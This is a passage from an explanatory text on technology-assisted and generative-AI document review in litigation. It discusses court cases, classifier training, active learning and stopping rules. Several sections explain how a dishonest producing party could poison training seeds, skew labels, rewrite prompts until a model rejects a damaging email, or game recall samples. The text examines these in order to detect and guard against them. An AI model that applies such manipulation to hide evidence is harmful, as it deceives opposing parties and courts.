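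The weak point in his reasoning is the word "modest", which understates the benefit in a cost-benefit test. The 1% figure is an elusion rate, and about 1% of the 15.6 million rejected documents is a large number next to the total that Biomet had to find. If the second search had cost $2 million and found all 147,000 missing documents, each would have cost about $14, while Biomet was already spending at least $9 to $14 for every responsive document the keywords had kept. The ruling might still have been right, since many of the missing documents may have repeated what the plaintiffs already had, but he could not establish that from the percentages alone.

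Biomet had offered to add search terms, but the plaintiffs replied that they did not know the company's terminology well enough to suggest any. Miller assumed that Biomet would give them the non-privileged documents from its random sample. This would help the plaintiffs, because any responsive documents in the rejected part of the sample would show them what words the keywords had missed. In August the plaintiffs returned to court, saying they could not propose terms intelligently without knowing which documents had trained the software. Miller wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) that Biomet had not suggested any way that identifying those documents would harm it. He warned that an unexplained failure to cooperate can make a court wonder what a party is hiding, though he had no power to compel Biomet to identify the documents.

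The order did not settle how much culling courts should allow in other cases, but judges have followed its general approach. In *Schulte*, for example, the court let LinkedIn cull documents with search terms before generative AI review because the plaintiffs had not shown that the terms were flawed.

### Qualcomm v. Broadcom

One notorious failure at this stage came in a case that did not involve TAR. In 2005 the chip company Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom for infringing two patents through products that used H.264, a video compression standard. Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had taken part in the Joint Video Team (JVT), which wrote the standard in 2002 and early 2003. Participants had to disclose patents that might be essential to the standard and license them free or on non-discriminatory terms, so Qualcomm could not bring the suit if it had participated.

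Qualcomm denied that it had been involved in the Joint Video Team (JVT). Broadcom asked for every document about Qualcomm's involvement, and Qualcomm promised to produce what it could find "after a reasonable search". It presented two employees in turn as its most knowledgeable witness on the subject without searching either one's computer, and both testified falsely. Broadcom had only one document suggesting that Qualcomm had been involved, a December 2002 list of members of a JVT email group that included the address of a Qualcomm engineer, Viji Raveendran.

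The trial began in January 2007. A junior lawyer preparing Raveendran to testify searched her laptop for the name of the email group and found 21 emails that Qualcomm had never produced. The trial team decided that Broadcom had not asked for them. Four days later, another of Qualcomm's lawyers told the judge there was no evidence that anyone had sent email to the group. Then, in cross-examination, Broadcom's lawyer asked Raveendran whether she had received emails from the group, and she admitted she had. Qualcomm handed over the 21 emails during the lunch break.

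After winning, Broadcom pressed for a proper search. By the end of June, Qualcomm had searched the email archives of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 documents that it should have produced. Filewrapper's *Judge sanctions Qualcomm for concealing over 200,000 pages of documents* (2007) quotes the trial judge, Rudi Brewster, who called the first 21 documents the "tip of the iceberg".

Qualcomm would have found the documents by searching the computers of the obvious people for "JVT", "H.264" or the group's name. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008), Magistrate Judge Barbara Major of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California held that Qualcomm had withheld them intentionally. It had found the later JVT documents, which did not harm its case, but missed the earlier ones, which destroyed it. She ordered Qualcomm to pay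 $8,568,633 towards Broadcom's legal costs, less what it paid under Brewster's separate award of costs. She also referred six of its outside lawyers to the State Bar of California.

Only some of the sanctions survived. Qualcomm did not appeal against the payment. Brewster had also declared both patents unenforceable in his *Order on Remedy* (2007). In *Qualcomm v Broadcom* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the findings of misconduct but limited the unenforceability to products using H.264. Brewster cancelled the sanctions against the lawyers in March 2008, two months after Major imposed them, because Qualcomm's claim of privilege had stopped the lawyers from explaining what their client had told them. After about fifteen months of further evidence, Major decided in April 2010 not to sanction any of the lawyers.

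Her second ruling, *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2010), explains how the search missed the documents. She saw no evidence that any lawyer had met the relevant engineers at the start, and the outside lawyers never learned how Qualcomm stored its data. One of them asked for the witnesses' own files. Qualcomm's paralegals answered that these probably duplicated material in company databases they were already searching, and he accepted this without checking. The lawyers repeatedly asked employees whether the company had been involved in the JVT, and the employees said no or kept quiet. Raveendran said she did not know whether a Qualcomm consultant had attended the meetings, although she had exchanged about 118 emails with him.

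Even a perfect TAR review of the databases Qualcomm searched would have missed the emails on Raveendran's laptop. Qualcomm could have found every responsive document in those databases and reported 100% recall. A sample of the rejected documents would have confirmed that figure, because the emails would not have been in the sample either. Broadcom found the gap through a document from outside Qualcomm and a well-chosen question at trial. Even then, it took three years to work out how far the lawyers were to blame.

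### Files the software cannot read

A document can also be collected but never reviewed. Search terms and most TAR software work on text that a processing program has extracted from each file. The program may extract nothing, or only gibberish, from files a person can read, such as a scanned letter, a photograph of a whiteboard or a handwritten note. Password-protected attachments and damaged files cause the same problem. A file without usable text matches no search term, so a keyword cull discards it even though nobody has judged it irrelevant.

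Most of this is accidental, but a dishonest party could do it on purpose, for instance by keeping its worst documents only as poor scans. Guha and colleagues, drawing on computer science research into ways to fool machine learning, warn that someone could also alter a document so that software consistently misjudges it. Altering a document is much riskier for the party than leaving a custodian off a list, because it is tampering with evidence, and an unaltered copy in someone else's mailbox could expose it.

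The first safeguard is a list of the files the processing program could not open or read, with the reason for each and what the party did about it. A program can fail without reporting an error, so the party should also look for files with suspiciously little text, such as a 30-page scan that yielded a dozen words. Running current text-recognition software on these files is usually cheap, and it may recover a good deal of text from archives that a company scanned years ago with older tools.

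The party should also sample what it excluded. Grossman and Cormack cite several decisions from 2007 to 2009 in which American judges told lawyers to test their search terms, and one called specifically for sampling. Parties sometimes exchange "hit reports", which list how many documents each term matched. These are a poor substitute for sampling because they leave out the documents that the terms missed. Sampling each kind of exclusion separately makes sense because a few thousand unreadable scans would barely appear in a random sample that also covered 15 million rejected emails. Reviewers checking the sample need to open the original files, because anyone who sees only the extracted text of a bad scan will mark it irrelevant too.

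For files the party never copied, the nearest equivalent is to search the mailboxes of a few people left off the list. Qualcomm's lawyers could have done this by searching one laptop for "JVT".

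## Training the software or instructing a language model

Once the collection is settled, the producing party's lawyers show the software what the request covers by labelling documents to train a classifier or writing instructions for a language model. The software then applies that party's interpretation of the request to documents that people might never read.

### How text becomes a score

A classifier works with numbers, so a program first converts each document to a list of numbers called features. The simplest scheme has one feature for every word in the collection, set to 1 if the document contains the word and 0 if it does not. This discards word order, so "the supplier warned the engineer" and "the engineer warned the supplier" have identical features.

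In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman used fragments of text instead of whole words. They took the first 30,000 bytes of each document (about 5,000 English words), including the sender, recipients, subject and date, and cut them into overlapping runs of four characters. The word "recall" gives "reca", "ecal" and "call". A misspelt "recal" still gives two of the three, so typing errors do limited harm. Text after the first 30,000 bytes, such as a damning passage on page 40 of a long report, has no effect on the score.

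Such routine-looking choices can keep the software from finding a document. Guha and colleagues point out that programs often keep only the 20,000 or so most common words in a collection and replace all the others with a single "unknown" marker. If "JVT", the name of the standards group in the Qualcomm case, fell outside the 20,000, the software could no longer tell an email about the JVT from an email about any other rare term. The documents would show no sign of this, and a judge would struggle to tell a trick from an ordinary design decision.

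The classifier then gives each feature a weight. Logistic regression, a common type, adds up the weights of the features a document contains, plus a constant, and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 50%, a total of 1 gives 73%, and a total of −1 gives 27%. During training, the program finds the weights. It starts with all of them at zero and scores the labelled documents. It then raises the weights of features in responsive documents that scored too low, lowers those in irrelevant documents that scored too high, and repeats until the scores fit the labels well. The scores are more useful for ranking documents than as probabilities, because a score of 73% does not guarantee that 73 in every 100 such documents are responsive.

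Cormack and Grossman mainly used a different classifier, a support vector machine, but got similar results when they repeated most of their experiments with logistic regression. How people chose the documents to label made much more difference.

### Choosing which documents to label

In passive learning, people choose the training documents or draw them at random, and the classifier has no influence on the choice. They train the classifier on this set, add more documents if the result looks poor, and use the final version to select documents from the rest of the collection.

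Simple active learning starts with a seed set of labeled documents. After each round of training, reviewers label the documents whose scores are closest to 50%. Their classification is least certain, so labeling them improves the classifier most. When further labels no longer help, training ends and the classifier sorts the remaining documents.

In continuous active learning (CAL), reviewers read the top-ranked documents and retrain the software after each round, until few new responsive documents appear. There is no separate training phase. A short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document is enough to start the process, according to Cormack and Grossman's *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015).

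Suppose a request asks for documents about an overheating battery. The seed set consists of a responsive test report containing the words "battery" and "overheating", and an irrelevant canteen notice containing "lunch" and "menu". To keep the arithmetic short, let each word's weight be the number of responsive training documents that contain it minus the number of irrelevant ones, and leave out the constant. A real classifier would adjust the weights more finely. Four emails remain unread:

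| Email | Words | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's report | overheating, smoke | 73% | Already read: responsive |
| Battery invoice | battery, invoice | 73% | Already read: not responsive |
| Customer complaint | smoke, refund | 50% | 73% |
| Lunch receipt | lunch, invoice | 27% | 12% |

In round 1, "battery" and "overheating" each have a weight of 1, so the engineer's report and the battery invoice rank highest. Reviewers read both and mark only the report responsive. After retraining, "battery" drops to 0 because it has appeared in one responsive and one irrelevant document. "Overheating" rises to 2, "smoke" gains a weight of 1, and "invoice" falls to −1. The customer complaint therefore ranks first in round 2, although it shares no words with the original test report. Once a reviewer marks it responsive, "refund" also gains weight, and other refund requests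 rise in round 3.

Simple active learning would have given reviewers the complaint in round 1 because its score was exactly 50%. Passive learning with only the two seed documents would have selected the engineer's report and the battery invoice, with no basis for including or excluding the complaint.

### The 2014 comparison

To compare the methods, Cormack and Grossman simulated eight review tasks. Four were different requests on one collection of about 724,000 documents from the 2009 TREC Legal Track. The other four came from real legal matters, each with its own collection of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. The simulation used labels from earlier reviews in place of a live reviewer, and the program retrained after every 1,000 documents. CAL and simple active learning began with 1,000 documents drawn from keyword search results, while passive learning used random documents throughout.

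The next table gives the number of documents, in thousands, that a reviewer would have had to read during training and review to find 75% of the responsive ones.

| Request | Responsive share | CAL | Simple active, best training size | Simple active, 2,000 training documents | Passive, best training size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 |
| An accounting standard | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 34 | 26 |
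| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 43 | 99 |
| Fantasy football | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 55 | 35 |
| Regulatory request A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 210 | 85 |
| Regulatory request B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 119 | 20 |
| Subpoena C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Regulatory request D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 60 | 37 |

Passive learning required roughly two to sixteen times as much reading as CAL, even at the best training size. Simple active learning nearly matched CAL when training stopped at the ideal moment, which the researchers identified with hindsight. Stopping after 2,000 documents often gave very poor results. With 8,000 training documents, simple active learning required reading only 10,000 to 14,000 documents in seven of the eight tasks, but in the eighth, request D, it required 53,000 against CAL's 18,000. A party that used many training documents would usually have done little extra reading by choosing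 simple active learning over CAL, though it could not have known beforehand how many were enough.

The study also found that crude keyword searches usually produced better seed sets than random sampling, which undermined a common belief that a seed set has to be random to be unbiased. The football query was just "football" or "eric bass", and it found about half the relevant documents. For the financial forecasts, a random seed set of 1,000 contained only two responsive documents. Starting from those two, CAL would have needed 637,000 of the collection's roughly 724,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 when it started from the keyword seed.

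The results call for some caution, partly because Grossman and Cormack have a commercial interest in CAL. In the four real matters, a document counted as responsive only if the original review had produced it, so the methods were not penalized for missing documents that the original review had also missed. The simulated reviewer also labeled a document the same way every time, which a tired person would not do.

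The labels were imperfect, and in two of the real matters more than half of the documents marked responsive were not responsive by the study's own standard. CAL still worked well, which is good evidence that it tolerates honest mistakes. But the researchers assumed that the reviewer was acting in good faith, and they did not test what happens when the reviewer would prefer the software to miss something.

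### Instructing a language model

A lawyer typically writes the instructions for a generative AI review by summarising the dispute, listing the people and code names involved, and explaining what to include and exclude. The model then classifies a sample of documents using these criteria, and lawyers label the same sample without seeing the model's answers.

When the model and the lawyer disagree, the lawyers work out why. The model may have misread the document, the lawyer may have made a mistake, or the instructions may be unclear. If the lawyers ask for emails about overheating, for example, the model might reject a customer's complaint about smoke. Adding "including smoke, burning smells and melted casings" to the instructions would fix this for every similar complaint at once. In a trained review, somebody would have to find and label an example first.

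The lawyers revise the instructions and test them again, ideally on fresh documents, because instructions tuned to one sample tend to perform better on that sample than on the rest of the collection. When the results are good enough, they stop changing the instructions and run the model on the whole collection. The model processes each document separately and usually returns a category and an explanation. People then check samples from the final run, as they would with a trained classifier.

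The outcome depends heavily on whose idea of responsiveness the instructions express. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a case study by the law firm Redgrave, which had run Relativity aiR on 45,004 documents from an opioid industry archive. Contract lawyers labelled the documents, somebody else wrote the prompts, and an expert judged a random sample of 1,000. The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those the contract lawyers had accepted. Redgrave reported much higher recall for aiR than for a review with a trained classifier. Cormack and Grossman reply that this may be partly because the prompt writer and the expert happened to agree about the request.

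Cormack and Grossman also found that the result changed a good deal depending on how they counted two groups of documents, those the model had labeled "marginal" and those for which it had returned errors. The review reached nearly 88% recall only if both groups counted as responsive. A party could therefore use a fair prompt and still lower its recall by treating "marginal" documents as non-responsive. A classifier's ranking can be cut off at any point, but the aiR results offered only two workable cut-offs, and the researchers saw no principled way to choose between them.

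With no seed set to inspect, a requesting party would want to read the instructions. An opposing lawyer can read a few pages of criteria in minutes and see that they cover only "confirmed" faults, whereas the same bias is hard to spot when spread over thousands of labels. But the final instructions are not enough to reconstruct the review. The requesting party would also need to know which version of the model the producing party used, which categories it treated as responsive, and which documents it tested the instructions on.

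Earlier drafts of a prompt matter too, because a producing party that knows of a damaging email could try one wording after another until the model rejects that email, then keep only the last version, which might look innocent. Lawyers also discard many drafts for good reasons, so a long revision history does not by itself prove manipulation. Redgrave was unusually open in giving Cormack and Grossman its case-study data, but it kept the prompts and its method of developing them confidential. A litigant has more reason to do so, unless it has agreed to exchange prompts, as the parties did in *Cerebras*.

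### Skewing the seed set

Guha and colleagues describe several ways to corrupt the training, using an imagined use of TAR in the Qualcomm case as their example. They stress that intent would be nearly impossible to prove because each distortion can also happen by accident.

Suppose both sides agree on responsive seed documents about the JVT and the patents, and Qualcomm then adds irrelevant examples that come from other mailing lists. The classifier may give the phrase "mailing list" a negative weight and rank emails from the JVT list lower. Each irrelevant example is correctly labelled, so an opponent who checked the labels one by one would find no errors.

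Random selection would stop a lawyer from picking the examples, but a party could still skew the sample by adding copies to the collection. If it made 1,000 copies of each irrelevant email that mentions the JVT, a random sample would probably include many of them. Removing exact duplicates prevents this, but it leaves near-duplicates, such as the successive drafts that an email program saves automatically. These drafts accumulate even when no one is trying to skew the sample. In its litigation with Oracle, Google accidentally produced eight saved drafts of one sensitive email.

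Selecting training documents at random can also create a blind spot, even if nobody intends it. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 1% of each type is relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about 100 spreadsheets, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of them would be relevant. The classifier might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. Choosing some training documents deliberately, for example by searching for relevant spreadsheets, avoids the problem.

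They find it hard to imagine such a bias lasting through CAL, because reviewers keep correcting the classifier and run out of the easy documents. Guha and colleagues are less confident. If a CAL review starts from an email discussing the patent, emails from the JVT list may stay near the bottom of the ranking for a long time, and the party may stop before reaching them. They cite a 2019 study by Christian Mahoney and colleagues in which the choice of seeds did affect CAL. One remedy from that study is to sort the collection into clusters of similar documents and take seeds evenly from all of them.

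The two positions differ less than they appear to. With continuous active learning (CAL), the seed set matters mainly when the party stops the review early, because a short review may not overcome a poor seed set as a long one does.

### Skewing the labels

A party that cannot bend the seed set can still read the request narrowly. Return to the overheating battery, and suppose a reviewer marks the engineer's report as not responsive because it mentions smoke but does not name the battery. After retraining, "overheating" falls from 2 to 0 and "smoke" from 1 to −1. The customer complaint, which would have scored 73%, now scores 27%. The reviewer never had to make a decision about the complaint. (In a real review, with thousands of labels, a single one would rarely matter this much.)

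Continuous active learning (CAL) does not protect against reviewers interpreting a document request too narrowly. Reviewers read the top-ranked documents and decide whether each is responsive. A narrow interpretation excludes responsive documents they see and pushes similar ones down the ranking, and more rounds of review reinforce this effect.

Scattered mistakes do much less damage, because they pull the weights in different directions and partly cancel out. For the opioid documents, Cormack and Grossman used the contract lawyers' labels on 2,000 documents to train S-CAL, a version of CAL in which people label only a sample. S-CAL's selections agreed with the expert slightly better than the contract lawyers' own labels did, scoring 0.36 to their 0.32 on the usual measure, which is the number of documents both sides call responsive divided by the number at least one side does. A classifier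 can apparently be more accurate than the careless reviewers who trained it, but it shouldn't be expected to correct a wrong definition that reviewers share and apply consistently.

Overly broad labels can also hide documents. Guha and colleagues suggest that Qualcomm could have told its reviewers to mark every technical specification for video compression as responsive. The software would then return batches of harmless specifications. Recall would look high because the review was finding nearly everything that met the loose definition, and Qualcomm might reasonably stop before the JVT emails came up. The requesting party would receive a large production and have little ground for complaining that Qualcomm had produced too little.

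### Several requests in one model

Requesting parties usually send dozens of requests at once, and training a separate classifier for each is expensive. A producing party may therefore label a document responsive if it falls under any of them, and train one classifier on those labels.

A classifier can miss the documents responsive to one request when another request covers far more. In Guha and colleagues' example, Broadcom asks for everything about Qualcomm's patent filings, which covers 100,000 documents, and everything about the JVT, which covers 21. The JVT emails make up 0.02% of the responsive documents. Even if reviewers label a few of them correctly, the classifier learns almost entirely from patent filings and may reject the other JVT emails. A review that missed all 21 but found every other responsive document would have 99.98% recall.

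Medical software has failed in a similar way. Guha and colleagues cite systems for reading chest X-rays that were often wrong on images with no chest drain, a tube doctors use to treat some patients. The systems apparently relied on the drain instead of the disease.

A party that understood this could combine the dangerous request with a huge harmless one. It might even welcome a broad extra request from its opponent. Requesting parties could also abuse the process by sending many overlapping requests and insisting on a separate model for each to drive up costs.

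There is some evidence that CAL copes better than this example suggests. In simulations, Cormack and Grossman (2015), *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, found that CAL efficiently reached high recall both overall and on each facet, meaning each distinct category of relevant information within a request. This is probably because once reviewers have read most of the common kinds of relevant document, the rarer kinds rank highest among those left.

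Guha and colleagues acknowledge the result but consider the tests too few. They want the experiment repeated with more collections, request sizes and learning algorithms before anyone dismisses the problem, given how often it appears elsewhere in machine learning.

The amount of labelling CAL requires is another reason for caution about the Broadcom example. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, note that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant documents. Reviewers might have to read most of the 100,000 patent documents before CAL ranked the JVT emails near the top. A party that stopped at 80% recall would miss about 20,000 responsive documents, which could include all 21 emails. The 2015 finding is reassuring about CAL when people label honestly and keep reviewing, but a party with something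 to hide controls how the documents are labelled and when the review stops.

A language model avoids this problem because it judges each document separately, so 100,000 patent filings cannot affect how it judges 21 emails. The party could still get the same result by describing the patent request in detail and the JVT request in half a line. For either kind of software, the simplest safeguard is to measure recall separately for each request, although 21 documents are very unlikely to turn up in a random sample.

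### Winfield v. City of New York

The claim that a party had trained its software on bad labels reached a federal court in 2017. Three African-American residents of New York were suing the city over its affordable housing lotteries, some of which reserved half the apartments for people already living in the district. They argued that this perpetuated segregation. Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker's ruling in *Winfield et al v City Of New York* (Parker, 2017) describes how the dispute over the software developed.

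The city had to search the files of 50 people, most of them in its housing department and the Mayor's Office. Its lawyers began by reading documents one at a time. The plaintiffs complained that this was too slow, and Parker directed the city to start using TAR. (A year earlier, in *Hyles*, Peck had refused to impose TAR on the same city.) The city trained the software first on documents its lawyers had already labelled, then in several further rounds.

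The plaintiffs then asked for more search terms on the files of five city planners and the commissioner in charge of homeless services. The city estimated that these would add 90,000 documents, which would cost about $248,000 to review. It agreed to all 665 terms provided it could use its trained software to cut down the results. The plaintiffs objected that the software was no good because the city's reviewers had read the requests too narrowly, marked responsive documents as irrelevant, and so trained the software to do the same.

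e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of Important New Case on Predictive Coding* (2017) calls this logic "impeccable". It is, provided the reviewers really did have the wrong idea of relevance. A few slips in a large review would not show that.

The plaintiffs had evidence only because the city had made a technical mistake. The city replaced irrelevant parts of emails and their attachments with blank sheets, but the text of a few of these parts remained readable in the electronic files. The plaintiffs found two documents that they said the city should have produced, and the city conceded that both were "arguably responsive". Both had been in the first round of training. The plaintiffs later found three more.

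A separate dispute over privilege added to the suspicion. Parker had ordered the city to justify withholding a sample of 80 documents. The city dropped its privilege claim for 15 of them but said they were not responsive after all. Parker read the 15 and found that nearly all were responsive to some degree, though most were only marginally relevant.

To test the complaint about training, Parker had the city describe its process in letters that she reviewed *in camera*, meaning privately. The letters showed that the seed set contained more than 7,200 documents, including random ones and chosen examples such as the plaintiffs' requests. The city had completed five full training rounds and then validated the results. It had also trained its reviewers on the issues in the case and given them all the plaintiffs' requests.

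Parker found nothing wrong with the process. She counted five documents that the city had wrongly rejected in the original review, plus the 15 it had relabelled later, out of about 100,000 reviewed. She thought so few errors were unlikely to have affected software trained on more than 7,000 documents. She wrote that judges should generally stay out of a party's review unless there is good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to produce specific documents that probably exist.

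Comparing the five errors with 100,000 documents was a mistake, because the plaintiffs could see only the rejected documents whose text had leaked, and they had picked out the ones that helped them. To estimate an error rate, Parker would have needed to know how many rejected documents had leaked. Five errors out of six would be alarming, but five out of 5,000 would give the plaintiffs very little reason to complain.

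Her private inspection was similarly limited. A judge can learn from a letter that a party used enough documents, ran enough rounds and gave its reviewers the requests, but she has to read the documents they rejected to know whether they judged relevance correctly. The city's validation might not have revealed an overly narrow reading of the requests either, because reviewers who shared that reading would have marked the same documents irrelevant in the validation sample.

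Parker ordered the city to hand over random samples of the non-privileged documents it had classed as non-responsive, because she thought the plaintiffs' examples suggested human errors that might have left gaps in the production. The city had to provide 300 documents from the housing department and the Mayor's Office by 22 December 2017. Another 100 were due by 12 January 2018 from the files of the planners and the homelessness commissioner, after the city had run the new search terms and its existing software. Only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could see the samples. If they found relevant documents, the two sides would have to discuss whether the software needed more training.

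The plaintiffs had asked for samples of documents that the software had ranked above the cut-off but the city's lawyers had then rejected, and of documents that had fallen just below the cut-off. The rejected documents would have been especially useful for exposing a narrow reading, because the software and the lawyers had disagreed about them. Parker's less targeted random samples mixed them with plainly irrelevant documents.

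Still, 300 documents are enough to expose a widespread problem. If 2% of the rejected documents were responsive, the plaintiffs could expect to find about six. But if a mistake affected only one rejected document in a thousand, they would have about a one-in-four chance of finding even one example.

Parker refused to order the city to reveal its cut-off or share its private letters, which she considered protected work product. However, she encouraged the city to explain the ranking voluntarily.

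## Deciding when to stop and estimating what was missed

Any review that ranks documents needs a cut-off, the point in the ranking below which lawyers read nothing. The producing party normally chooses it, and in *Winfield*, New York City kept its cut-off private. Rule 26(g) sets no minimum recall. Guha and colleagues report that lawyers often consider a search adequate if its estimated recall is at least 70%, and that reviews typically stop between 70% and 80%. At those levels, the review misses 20–30% of the responsive documents, which may include the damaging ones.

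### Stopping when the yield falls

Reviewers using CAL find many responsive documents early and fewer later, so the stopping rule that takes the least extra work is to stop when the yield gets low. Cormack and Grossman devised a precise version called the knee rule. The curve of responsive documents found against documents read climbs steeply and then bends. Li and Kanoulas (2020) explain in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* that the rule locates this bend and ends the review once the slope after it is less than, say, a sixth of the slope before it. If reviewers found 6,000 responsive documents among the first 10,000 and the curve then bent, they would stop when fewer than one in ten of the documents after the bend were responsive.

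The yield also shows what it would cost to continue. If review costs $2 a document, finding one more responsive document costs about $20 when one in ten is responsive and $200 when one in a hundred is. Cormack and Grossman use the slope of the curve in this way to judge whether more review would be proportionate.

But reviewers cannot tell from the yield how many responsive documents remain, which is why Li and Kanoulas call the knee rule "blind". A low yield may mean that few are left, or that the software cannot recognise the rest. In the earlier battery example, reviewers might run out of engineers' reports and stop before the classifier had learned to recognise customers' complaints about smoke.

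The yield also depends on the producing party's labels, since every responsive document that a reviewer marks irrelevant lowers it and brings the stopping point closer. A record of the yield in each round would show if a party had stopped after a single low-yield batch, but not if its reviewers had applied a narrow definition of responsiveness from the start.

A language model usually classifies the whole collection in one run, so reviewers can't use a falling yield of relevant documents to decide when to stop, and they can estimate how much the model missed only by sampling.

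### Stopping at a target recall

A party that has promised 80% recall needs to estimate how many responsive documents exist. The most direct way is to label a random sample before the review starts. Suppose 20 of 2,000 documents drawn from a collection of a million are responsive. That suggests a total of 10,000, so the party reviews until it has found 8,000.

Practitioners call this the countdown method. Lewis, Yang and Frieder consider it seriously flawed because it ignores sampling error (*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, 2021). With only 20 responsive documents in the sample, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 6,100 to 15,400. If it is 15,400, a party that stops after finding 8,000 has reached 52% recall, not the 80% it believes. If it is 6,100, the party can read the entire collection without finding 8,000.

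Li and Kanoulas update their estimate after every round of review instead of relying on a single early one. Their software draws documents at random in each round but gives highly ranked ones a better chance of selection, so reviewers find responsive documents while they gather data for the estimate. To correct for the uneven odds, the software counts each responsive document in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A document that had a 50% chance counts as two, and one that had a 2% chance counts as 50. The sum estimates the number of responsive documents in the collection.

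Reviewers can use the estimate of the total number of responsive documents in two ways. Suppose they aim to find 80% of these documents and have found 8,000, and the current estimate is 9,800 with a standard error of 600. Under the optimistic rule, they stop, because 8,000 is more than 80% of 9,800, or 7,840. Under the conservative rule, they add the standard error to the estimate and continue until they have found 80% of 10,400, or 8,320.

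*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a different statistical method, which estimates the size of a population that nobody has fully counted. It too has an optimistic and a conservative version. In simulations, one conservative version reached recall similar to earlier methods with less reading.

Software can also learn when to stop from collections whose relevant documents are already known. In *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, Bin-Hezam (2025) trained a single model for several recall targets and tested it on six collections, including a legal one. Even if the model stops at sensible points on average, a judge would want to know whether it does so for the collection in her case, which may be unlike any the model learned from.

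Methods that change which documents reviewers see are also hard to adopt. Lewis and colleagues point out that most commercial review software does not let users change how it selects documents. Lawyers also add documents from keyword searches and other sources at unpredictable times, which disrupts the sampling scheme.

### Testing until the review passes

Checking a sample after every round and stopping as soon as estimated recall reaches the target produces estimates that are too high. A random sample will sometimes overstate recall by chance, and a party that stops at the first good result is more likely to stop on one of those samples.

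Lewis and colleagues use a simple case to prove that a review can fall short of its target recall if it stops when a sample reaches that target. Every document in a large collection is relevant, and the target is 50% recall. Before the review, someone draws ten documents at random. The reviewers then work through the collection and stop when they have come across five of the ten. Recall in the sample is then exactly 50%, but true recall averages about 45%. If the reviewers happen to reach the fifth sampled document early, they stop early, and nothing afterwards corrects the mistake.

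The bias can be much larger when a party draws a new sample for each test. Many reviewers read until they are finding few responsive documents, then check a random sample of the rejected documents. If the sample contains a responsive document, they use it as training data, review some more and test again. They stop when a sample contains no responsive documents.

Suppose elusion is 1% and each sample contains 300 documents. A single sample has about a 5% chance of containing no responsive documents, so one test is a reasonably strict check. If the party tests ten times and elusion stays at 1%, the chance that at least one sample comes up empty is about 40%. With 900,000 documents in the null set, the party would be leaving 9,000 responsive documents behind, but the sample it reported would suggest zero. (In practice the extra training may lower elusion between tests, and the problem is smaller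 if it does.)

This bias can arise without dishonesty, because testing again after a failure feels like diligence. A party that wanted a flattering figure could also keep drawing samples and report only the last one. The requesting party should therefore ask how many samples the other side drew, when it drew them and what each contained. Better still, the protocol can require a final sample that plays no part in the decision to stop. Lewis and colleagues do not object to an estimate from such a sample. But if the producing party gets a bad result, resumes the review and draws another "final" sample, the bias returns, so it should have to report both results.

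### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Lewis and colleagues propose a stopping rule that allows for this bias from the start. Before the review, people label random documents until they have found a set number of responsive ones. The party then calculates how many of these the reviewers must find before stopping. The reviewers do not know which documents they are.

With 14 sample documents and a target of 80% recall, the reviewers must find all 14. If their recall were only 80%, the chance of finding all 14 would be 0.8^14, or 4.4%, and at lower recall it would be smaller. Finding all 14 therefore lets the party claim at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. A sample of 13 would be too small, because the chance of finding them all at 80% recall would be 5.5%.

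With a larger sample, the reviewers can stop before they have found every document in it. The next table uses Lewis and colleagues' figures for an 80% target at 95% confidence. The last column shows how many random documents people would have to label to collect each sample if 1% of the collection were responsive.

| Responsive documents in the sample | Number the reviewers must find | Share of the sample | Random documents to label |
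|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

With 50 sample documents, a party that stopped at the first passing estimate would stop at 40. This rule makes it wait for 45, because the guarantee requires the extra five.

Small samples often make the review longer. With a sample of 14, all of which must be found, reviewers may have to keep reading just to find the last one. One test category came from a collection that took 805 batches of 200 documents to read in full. In the worst of 100 trials with a 14-document sample, the review stopped after batch 759. Cormack and Grossman had earlier proposed a similar rule, which required reviewers to find all of ten sample documents. Lewis and colleagues confirm that it guarantees 70% recall, and in fact slightly over 74%, but they warn that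 one labelling error could have large consequences. If someone wrongly labels an irrelevant sample document as responsive, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the reviewers may read almost everything before they reach it.

Lewis and colleagues observe that a litigant who must produce 80% of the relevant documents, but would like to produce none, is no happier if its contractor delivers 90%. Researchers have often treated recall above the target as a bonus, but a producing party might pay for a larger sample to avoid handing over more than it has to. The requesting party has the opposite interest and might prefer a smaller sample.

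Until these rules appeared, the lack of a sound general guarantee discouraged some lawyers from using CAL. Lewis and colleagues mention a model agreement from the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division that covered only reviews with separate training and review phases. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reserves rules like the knee for cases that do not need a statistical guarantee. However, the guarantee accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that people labelled the sample correctly, and the producing party's lawyers usually do the labelling.

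### From elusion to recall

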